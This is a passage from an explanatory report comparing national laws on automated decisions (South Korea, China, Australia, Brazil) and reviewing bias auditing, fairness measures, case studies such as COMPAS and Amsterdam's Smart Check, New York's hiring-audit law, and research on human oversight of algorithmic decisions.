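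The person can ask for an explanation of such a decision, and can refuse it if it significantly affects their rights or duties. Under the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation of the *Personal Information Protection Act*, unless the controller has a compelling reason to do neither, it must then either stop applying the decision or take measures such as processing the case again with human involvement and explaining the result. It must also publish its criteria and procedures for automated decisions so that people can easily find them.

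In South Korea, people cannot refuse an automated decision if the controller relied on their consent, on a legal provision or obligation, or on the need to conclude or perform a contract with them. Lenders and employers normally rely on these grounds, so the exceptions remove most of the right to refuse. Under the GDPR, a controller that relies on consent or contract must still offer human intervention, but in South Korea the person gets only an explanation.

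Article 37-2 also excludes automatic decisions that administrative authorities make under a separate statute. That leaves mostly decisions that rest on other grounds, such as a company's legitimate interests. An example might be a platform's decision to suspend a seller's account to prevent fraud.

The lender would have to start with a different law, the Credit Information Act. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, a law firm's guide last reviewed in January 2025, Article 36-2 of that act takes precedence when companies evaluate credit without involving their employees. Its provisions are similar, but the exceptions may not be identical.

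The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces Article 37-2. A person who suffers damage from a breach can also sue the controller, which must pay unless it proves it acted without intent or negligence. This rule helps applicants considerably because they rarely have evidence of what happened inside the company.

### Supervision of high-impact AI in South Korea

A second Korean law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 together with its enforcement decree, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. It requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI, whether or not the software decides alone. High-impact AI means systems used in listed sectors that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes energy, drinking water, health care, hiring and loan screening.

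When the ministry published the draft decree for South Korea's AI Basic Act in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. One complaint was that the definition of high-impact AI is too narrow. Industry objected that the rules would make Korean AI less competitive.

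The supervision duty is fairly concrete. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, an operator has to:

- define when and how people can intervene;
- provide ways to interrupt the system and reverse what it has done;
- set schedules for inspection and maintenance;
- train staff in the model's scope and limits, and in how to escalate problems.

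This closely resembles Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. If the lender discovered that a faulty income field had caused 200 refusals, it would need a procedure for finding and reversing them.

Operators must also publish the names and contact details of the people who manage and supervise the system, and keep records of their safety measures for five years, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Publishing the names tells applicants whom to contact, but the named supervisor may be blamed for failures that only senior managers could have prevented, unless the operator has also given the supervisor the authority to stop the system.

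The act imposes these duties on AI business operators, meaning companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. A company that only uses a purchased tool on its own job applicants may count as a user and have none of these duties. The lender should first settle whether it is an operator or a user, since the deployer is often the only organisation that can correct a particular decision.

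In South Korea, operators need only "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act and can order operators to correct violations. The September 2025 draft decree mentioned a possible grace period after the start date, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Operators should check with the ministry whether it has begun to impose fines.

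### China's Article 24

China's Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since 1 November 2021. It defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse or evaluate things such as a person's habits, finances, health or credit, and to make a decision. The duties in Article 24 depend on the kind of decision.

In China, every organisation that makes automated decisions must do so transparently and produce fair results. It must not set unreasonably different prices or other terms of trade for different people, a rule that addresses consumers' complaints that apps charged loyal customers more than new ones. An organisation that uses automated decisions for marketing must offer a version that doesn't rely on personal characteristics, or an easy way to decline.

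In China, if an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, they can demand an explanation and refuse to have the organisation decide by automated means alone. Unlike the Korean right, this right to refuse has no exception for consent or contract. A rejected loan applicant could insist that the lender not decide by software alone.

Article 24 does not specify what must happen next. The lender would presumably have to involve a person, but the article sets no deadline and no standard for that person's competence or authority. It also doesn't specify whether a refusal cancels a decision the organisation has already made. A lender could respond by having an employee confirm the original score, and the applicant would have to argue that the decision was still automated in substance.

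In China, an organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal information for automated decisions, and keep the report for at least three years. The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates enforcement with other ministries and local authorities. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. People can also sue an organisation that rejects their request to exercise a right.

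### Australia's privacy policy disclosures

Australia's Parliament added the new duty to the Privacy Act in December 2024, with a two-year delay. From 10 December 2026, an organisation must disclose automated decisions in its privacy policy if three conditions hold:

1. it has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one;
2. the decision could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly, for better or worse;
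3. the program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially. These requirements cover the lender's score even if a reviewer studies every file. Adding a token reviewer would only move the refusals from the list of decisions made by programs alone to the list of decisions to which programs contribute, and the disclosure would be misleading if the reviewer had no influence.

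Australia's duty covers decisions made after the start date, including those made by older systems. Most businesses with annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act.

These provisions do not require a lender to tell an applicant that software refused her loan or to give reasons, and they give her no right to human review. She would have to read the privacy policy and work out that it applied to her. In 2023 the government accepted a proposal for a right to request meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but the 2024 amendments did not include it. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces the disclosure duty. Its staff can check a published policy without entering the company, but they cannot tell from the policy alone whether the company has put its decisions on the right list.

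### Brazil's review without a person

Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD), passed in August 2018, originally gave people the right to have "a natural person" review decisions based solely on automated processing. That December, before the right took effect, President Michel Temer removed the reference to a person by provisional measure, a decree that needs later approval from Congress. Congress restored human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it that July, and the veto stood.

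Article 20 now gives people a right to request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including those that define their consumer or credit profile. The lender could comply by running the application through its model again, or through a second model. Rerunning it would catch a corrupted file or a mistyped income, but wouldn't help an applicant whose circumstances neither model can represent.

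Bolsonaro justified the veto by arguing that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. He also warned in the veto message of harm to credit-risk analysis and the supply of loans. The 150 hours a month that such reviews might take would burden the lender but hardly threaten its business. A start-up that grants tiny loans within seconds could have a better case. However, the vetoed paragraph required the data protection authority to consider an organisation's size and volume of processing when it wrote the detailed rules, so the authority could already have protected small firms.

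The controller must explain its criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secrets. If it withholds information on that ground, the data protection authority (ANPD) may audit the system for discrimination. This is a useful check on companies that rely on secrecy, as SCHUFA did in Germany, but the applicant cannot compel an audit. The ANPD can fine companies up to 2% of their Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation.

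Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, may restore a right to human review. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 covers decisions by high-risk systems, though the right depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies took up the bill in 2025. It is unclear whether the Chamber has voted since, so a deployer should check before relying on Article 20 alone.

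### The five countries compared

Quebec has its own row in the table because its act applies to companies, while Canada's federal directive applies to government departments. "Human decision" means a person must decide before the result takes effect.

| Law | Notice | Explanation | Refusal | Human review | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, federal directive | Yes; the 2023 text exempted Level I | Published in general form; individual reasons for refusals at higher levels | No | Only through existing appeals | Levels III and IV |
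| Quebec, section 12.1 | Yes, by the time of the decision | On request | No | Chance to put one's case to staff able to review | No |
| South Korea, Article 37-2 | Published criteria and procedures | On request | Yes, except under consent, law or contract | One possible response to a refusal or request for an explanation | No |
| China, Article 24 | General duty of transparency | On request, for major effects | Yes, for major effects | Not specified | Only if the person refuses automation |
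| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | In the privacy policy | No | No | No | No |
| Brazil, Article 20 | No specific duty | On request, subject to trade secrets | No | Review, but not necessarily by a person | No |

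## Checking the system for bias

The rights to an explanation and a review help people one at a time, but finding bias means comparing whole groups.

Discrimination law is the main reason to check an automated system for bias. In the EU, the UK and the US, a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. Europeans call this indirect discrimination and Americans call it disparate impact. It can be unlawful even if nobody intended it, so a lender can break the law with a model that contains no information about sex or ethnic origin.

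### How bias gets into a model

A model fitted to past decisions reproduces any bias in those decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its earlier admissions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with immigrant backgrounds, apparently because the school's selectors had done the same. The hypothetical lender would have this problem if it fitted its model to its loan officers' past approvals, but not if it used repayment records.

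Leaving sex or ethnic origin out of the data only partly prevents bias, because other facts can act as proxies for them. A postcode, for example, can indicate a person's ethnic origin. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a survey of methods for testing hiring software, describes an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". Even if that word were removed, hobbies, career breaks and college names could still indicate an applicant's sex.

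Developers can also choose the wrong target for the model to predict. A well-documented example is a commercial algorithm that a large American teaching hospital used to select patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Science* in 2019, using the scores and medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. At the score where the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

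The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. When the researchers simulated a selection that treated equally ill patients alike, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A version that predicted both health and cost reduced the gap in illness by 84%.

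An audit that checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have found little wrong, because the algorithm was about equally accurate for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had a separate measure of illness. The lender should likewise ask what its model predicts. "Missed a payment in the first year" is easy to record, but it also counts people who paid a week late and then repaid everything.

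The model's predictions for group B are less certain if few past borrowers came from that group or if their credit histories are short. A lender could withhold uncertain predictions and let staff decide those cases alone, but Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that this could itself be unlawful discrimination in the UK, because applicants from the smaller group would wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they got. They prefer showing the prediction with a warning, but are unsure whether the warning improves decisions.

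Decisions also shape the data that developers use to build the next version of a system. If police officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they record more crime there, and a model fitted to those records will recommend more patrols. The effect is harder to notice in lending, where refused applicants leave no repayment record with the lender. If the lender's model is wrong about them, the next version will probably be wrong too.

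### COMPAS and two meanings of fair

In 2016, a dispute over COMPAS showed that people can agree on the figures and still disagree about whether a system is biased. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

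Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a given score meant much the same for both groups. Both sides calculated correctly, but ProPublica's measure matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, while a judge needs Northpointe's to decide how far to trust a score.

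Both sides used data on new charges, not crime itself, and charges depend partly on whom the police stop. If officers arrested Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the high scores counted as correct predicted only how the police would act.

### Measuring the lender's decisions

The lender approves 75% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, which gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.67 (50 divided by 75). Since 1978, American employment regulators have used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look. For a lender, a ratio below 0.8 is only a convenient warning sign and does not prove discrimination. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, notes that EU law has no equivalent number.

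The ratio of approval rates is also a poor test when approval is common. A lender that approved 98% of group A and 90% of group B would have a ratio of 0.92 and pass easily, even though it refused people in group B five times as often. The lender should therefore calculate the ratio of refusal rates as well.

Neither ratio accounts for who would have repaid. Suppose the model is much less accurate than in the earlier examples and wrongly refused 600 applicants in group A and 450 in group B. Suppose also that someone knew whether each applicant would have repaid.

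| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 6,300 (79%) | 1,400 (70%) |
| Approved applicants | 6,000 (75%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 600 of 6,300 (9.5%) | 450 of 1,400 (32%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 5,700 of 6,000 (95%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Bad risks approved | 300 of 1,700 (18%) | 50 of 600 (8%) |

A creditworthy person in group B is more than three times as likely to be refused as one in group A. Yet the lender could make Northpointe's argument, since 95% of the people it approves in each group repay.

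The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity in 2017 that connects these measures. For any one group, let *p* be the share of applicants who are creditworthy, *V* the share of approved applicants who repay, *W* the share of creditworthy applicants refused, and *M* the share of bad risks approved. Then:

*M* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *W*)

This follows from counting the bad risks that the lender approves. In a group of *N* applicants, the lender approves *pN*(1 − *W*) creditworthy ones and, for each of them, (1 − *V*)/*V* bad risks. Dividing the number of approved bad risks by the number of bad risks in the group, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives *M*. For group B, this is 2.33 × 0.053 × 0.68, or 8%, as in the table.

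Suppose the lender wants all three measures to be equal for both groups. It keeps *V* at 95% and lowers *W* for group B to 9.5%. The identity then gives an *M* of 18% in group A but 11% in group B, because *p* differs. If the groups differ in the share of their members who are creditworthy, at least one of the three measures must differ too, unless the model never approves a bad risk. The same problem arose with COMPAS, because 51% of the Black defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

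Organisations can misuse this result as an excuse. It rules out equality on every measure, but it does not explain the lender's gap between 9.5% and 32%, which a better model could close without lowering the 95% repayment rate. The lender couldn't close the gap just by relaxing the threshold for group B. To reach a ratio of 0.8, it would have to approve 200 more people in that group. If they resembled its other refused applicants, 110 would fail to repay, although those closest to the threshold should repay somewhat more often. Setting separate thresholds by ethnic group or sex may also be unlawful direct discrimination. Better information about group B, such as records of rent payments for people who have never had a loan, is a more promising remedy.

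The lender still has to choose which measure matters most, and it should choose before seeing the results. The share of creditworthy applicants refused is the natural choice if the main harm is that people miss out on loans they could have repaid.

### What a real lender cannot see

No real lender can complete that table, because it learns whether the people it approved repay but never whether those it refused would have repaid. It can calculate only the approval rates and the 95% from its own records, which helps explain why lenders like those measures.

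The most direct solution is to approve a small random sample of applicants the model would have refused. If the lender did this for 100 refused applicants from group B, it would expect about 45 to repay, and the result would probably fall between 35 and 55. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. But the other 55 or so would default, which would cost the lender money and leave those borrowers in debt. Consumer credit law may also forbid lending to people the lender expects to default. Approving only applicants who narrowly missed the threshold is safer, but it gives no information about people far below it.

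Credit agencies can sometimes report whether a refused applicant got a similar loan elsewhere and repaid it. These reports are cheap to use, but the other lender may have known something favourable about those applicants that made them more likely to repay than other refused applicants.

The lender can also compare repayment rates among applicants who narrowly passed in each group. If 90% repay in group A and 96% in group B, the lender has been holding group B to a stricter standard. This check needs no data on refused applicants, but it can miss bias if the score is less reliable for one group.

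Reviewers can re-examine a sample of refused files from both groups to look for wrong incomes or missing documents. This finds factual errors, but reviewers, like the model, don't know what would have happened if the applications had been approved. Whether reviewers correct a model's bias when they check its decisions is a separate question.

### Language models that screen applicants

Tests of hiring software are easier to run because researchers can submit the same CV twice and change only the name, so any consistent difference in the result must come from the name. Several teams have done this with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and their results conflict.

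Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) gave five models about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names, experience and education. The models tended to score women higher than similar men but scored Black men lower than similar white men. At a realistic cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

David Rozado (2025) had 22 language models choose between pairs of equally qualified candidates, one with a male name and one with a female name, across 70 occupations. They chose the woman 57% of the time. They also chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so the order of the CVs mattered more than sex. An employer can offset the order effect by running each comparison in both orders.

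Hayate Iso and colleagues (2025) found that newer models were less biased by sex and race when matching CVs to jobs, but still significantly biased by educational background. The lower bias by sex and race may partly reflect simple test conditions. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that bias appeared when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in simple tests, no longer removed the bias. Changing how the models represented race and sex internally reduced the gaps to below 2.5%.

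In an experiment with mortgage applications, Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) found that a language model recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to avoid bias almost eliminated this gap.

An employer cannot conclude from these studies that language models favour or disfavour any particular group. The direction of the bias changes with the model, the prompt and the task, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested. Discrimination against men or white people is also unlawful, so an employer cannot defend a system by showing that it favours women or Black candidates. An employer can apply the studies' method to its own system by taking its own prompt, job advertisements and cut-off, swapping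 the names on several hundred CVs, and counting how many decisions change. It should repeat every run, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and test again whenever the supplier changes the model.

Swapping names detects whether the system reacts to the name, but not whether it reacts to career breaks or part-time jobs, which are more common among women. An employer also needs the results for its real applicants to detect those reactions.

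### What an audit of a whole hiring process found

Galdón-Clavell's audit in Barcelona used real results from about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, from 2017 to 2022. Staff there search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and draw up shortlists for employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so a check on the overall figures would have found no problem.

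The gaps appeared in smaller groups. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 0.79 of men's, and for full-time jobs it was 0.76. For women aged 46 to 55 the ratio was 0.77. There were no candidates aged 55 and over, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The auditors found this by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. Selection-rate ratios could not have revealed it, because they cover only people who enter the process.

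These figures don't establish discrimination. The data contained nothing about qualifications or experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. The auditors also couldn't tell whether the platform, the staff or the pool of applicants caused a given gap. Staff kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for including someone, and TalentClue did not disclose how it matched or ranked candidates. Barcelona Activa therefore could not investigate its own results.

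The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, without any documented attempt to reduce it. Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations need continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits. Her company, Eticas, sells audits, but the figures support her conclusion, since an audit in either year would have given a misleading picture of the other.

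### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to build an unbiased system and, more unusually, let outsiders examine the result. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for further investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

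According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), developers fitted Amsterdam's welfare model to 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Its design showed how each fact contributed to the score. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates got the city to drop some variables but still opposed the project. It argued in March 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

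Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the first test, which used real applications but had no consequences for the applicants. The model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants (40%) than non-Dutch ones (33%), so, as with COMPAS, which group fared worse depended on the measure.

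The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its developers reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had made a significant error and more weight to those in which they had not. They did the reverse for Western nationalities. In a new test, the gap between these groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and people without children grew.

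Chouldechova's identity shows that the measures cannot all be equal across groups when the groups differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it presents it as a mathematical certainty that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Reweighting, however, adds no information about anyone, so it mostly shifts errors from one group to another.

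In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than the staff at finding applications with errors. In November the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

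The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which is right. They may both be correct on bias. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of 800 women and 80 of 800 men. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A pilot of this size could not have shown whether the model was fair. The official stopped it because the city could not rule out discrimination, which is a sensible rule when mistakes lead to people being investigated.

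Amsterdam had also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations seldom do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to having caseworkers do the flagging.

The public record does not yet reflect these results. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists as an advantage that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. That finding came from tests before the pilot. Anyone who relies on a published claim of fairness should check which version of the model it describes and whose data the organisation used to test it.

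### Testing for bias with sensitive data

The EU's AI Act will make some of this testing compulsory. From December 2027, Article 10 will require the provider of a high-risk system on the Act's list to examine its training and test data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article does not specify a measure of bias or a maximum gap between groups. A provider could therefore comply while publishing only the measure on which its model does best, so a lender buying a model should ask for several measures.

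To compare how a system treats different ethnic groups, an organisation has to know which applicants belong to each group. Ethnic origin is one of the GDPR's special categories of data, which organisations generally may not use. Sex and age are not special categories, so lenders can already test for bias by sex or age with ordinary safeguards. They often can't test for ethnic bias, so a ban meant to protect minorities makes discrimination against them harder to find.

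The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, if this was strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, were not enough. Providers had to restrict access to the data, not share it, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The lender can therefore use it even if it bought its model. The Commission had also proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary", but the data protection authorities and the member states' governments resisted this. A deployer should check the published wording of Article 4a before relying on the looser test.

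The lender should store the answers where the scoring software can't access them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit tool that follows this rule and uses protected characteristics only to check decisions. Some applicants will refuse to state their ethnic origin, and they may differ from those who answer. An audit should report how many applicants didn't answer, and whether the result would change if most of them belonged to one group.

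### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit must report selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing it, although the employer may be breaking other laws.

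For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for evidence of compliance. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Galdón-Clavell describes all 391 employers as covered by the law, but Wright and colleagues stress that outsiders cannot know whether they are. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered.

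Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result has good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could prompt a discrimination claim that costs far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación, Tanigawa-Lau and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and judged them incomplete evaluations of bias. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits.

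According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller found in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. When the staff called the city's hotline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

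Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations before receiving complaints, citing a lack of resources. That refusal undermines much of the rest, because candidates can hardly complain about a tool if the employer never disclosed using it.

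Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to give notice of its use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). A ban on discriminatory results gives an employer a reason to test for bias even if nobody asks for the report. Colorado, by contrast, dropped its duty to take care against algorithmic discrimination.

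### When the supplier's software discriminates

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools from suppliers. An American lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, will help settle whether those suppliers are also liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and received no offers. He sued Workday itself, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

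Workday replied that it only supplies software and employs none of the applicants. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports that in July 2024 the federal court in northern California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly given it the job of screening out applicants. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported this theory.

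In 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, who may number in the millions, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court has since approved a notice to those applicants and ordered Workday to hand over its customer list.

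Workday then argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but their decisions don't bind courts in California. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, according to HR Dive. A higher court could still disagree, which would end the age claim without a ruling on whether the software was biased.

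No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and it is unclear whether the case has progressed since. Employers remain liable for their own hiring decisions however the case against Workday ends, so an employer using such a tool should negotiate access to the test results and selection data before signing the contract. Without them, like Barcelona Activa, it would be unable to tell whether a gap came from the software or from its own staff.

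## Setting up the overseer's job

A bias check can reveal that a system treats one group worse than another, but it doesn't correct individual refusals. A reviewer has to do that, and the organisation must decide at what stage she reviews a decision, what she sees and when, what she may change, how long she gets, and how managers train and evaluate her. On most of the evidence, people are poor at correcting software, and some ways of arranging the job make them worse at it.

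### How people go wrong when they check software

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much, produces two kinds of error. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm, or follow a wrong recommendation even though the file contradicts it. Experts are susceptible too. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so experience helped, but they still got most of the misleading cases wrong.

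Anchoring adds to the problem, because a reviewer who sees a score of 430 before opening the file is likely to think a gap in employment confirms it. Scores also change what people pay attention to. In simulated court cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

People also reject good advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode a tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and they were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Telling overseers to be more sceptical isn't enough, because they may become sceptical of the wrong recommendations.

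*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than people, but when it was not, the two together did better than either alone.

The hypothetical lender should therefore find out how well its reviewers predict repayment without the score. If the model predicts better, reviewers who overrule it on a hunch will mostly make decisions worse. They can still add facts that the model lacks, such as a payslip that contradicts the recorded income.

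Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored reports of neglect and abuse. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, staff overrode many of them. They seem to have managed this because they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge the case without the score.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals who oversee an AI system prevent it from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also played a game in which they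 received a loan, saw it triple in value and chose how much to pay back.

The researchers then fitted models to the results. The "generic" models used sex, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. They favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" models left out sex and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

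The professionals took little notice of either kind of model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair models no more often than the discriminatory ones. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The models still affected who was successful. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those with a fair model favoured neither sex, and those with a generic model discriminated against women. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair ones did not remove nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences mattered about equally in all three groups.

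Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That fits the 55%, but the result for women is more worrying because it means overseers can reject a large share of recommendations and still let the system's bias through. A lender therefore can't cite frequent overrides as proof that its reviewers are a safeguard.

The overseers in the experiment knew only what the generic models used about each applicant, so mistakes were harder to catch than if they'd had a payslip or a telephone call to check against. But they also had no employer to please, which made their job easier. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and participants put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

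### Green's case against relying on overseers

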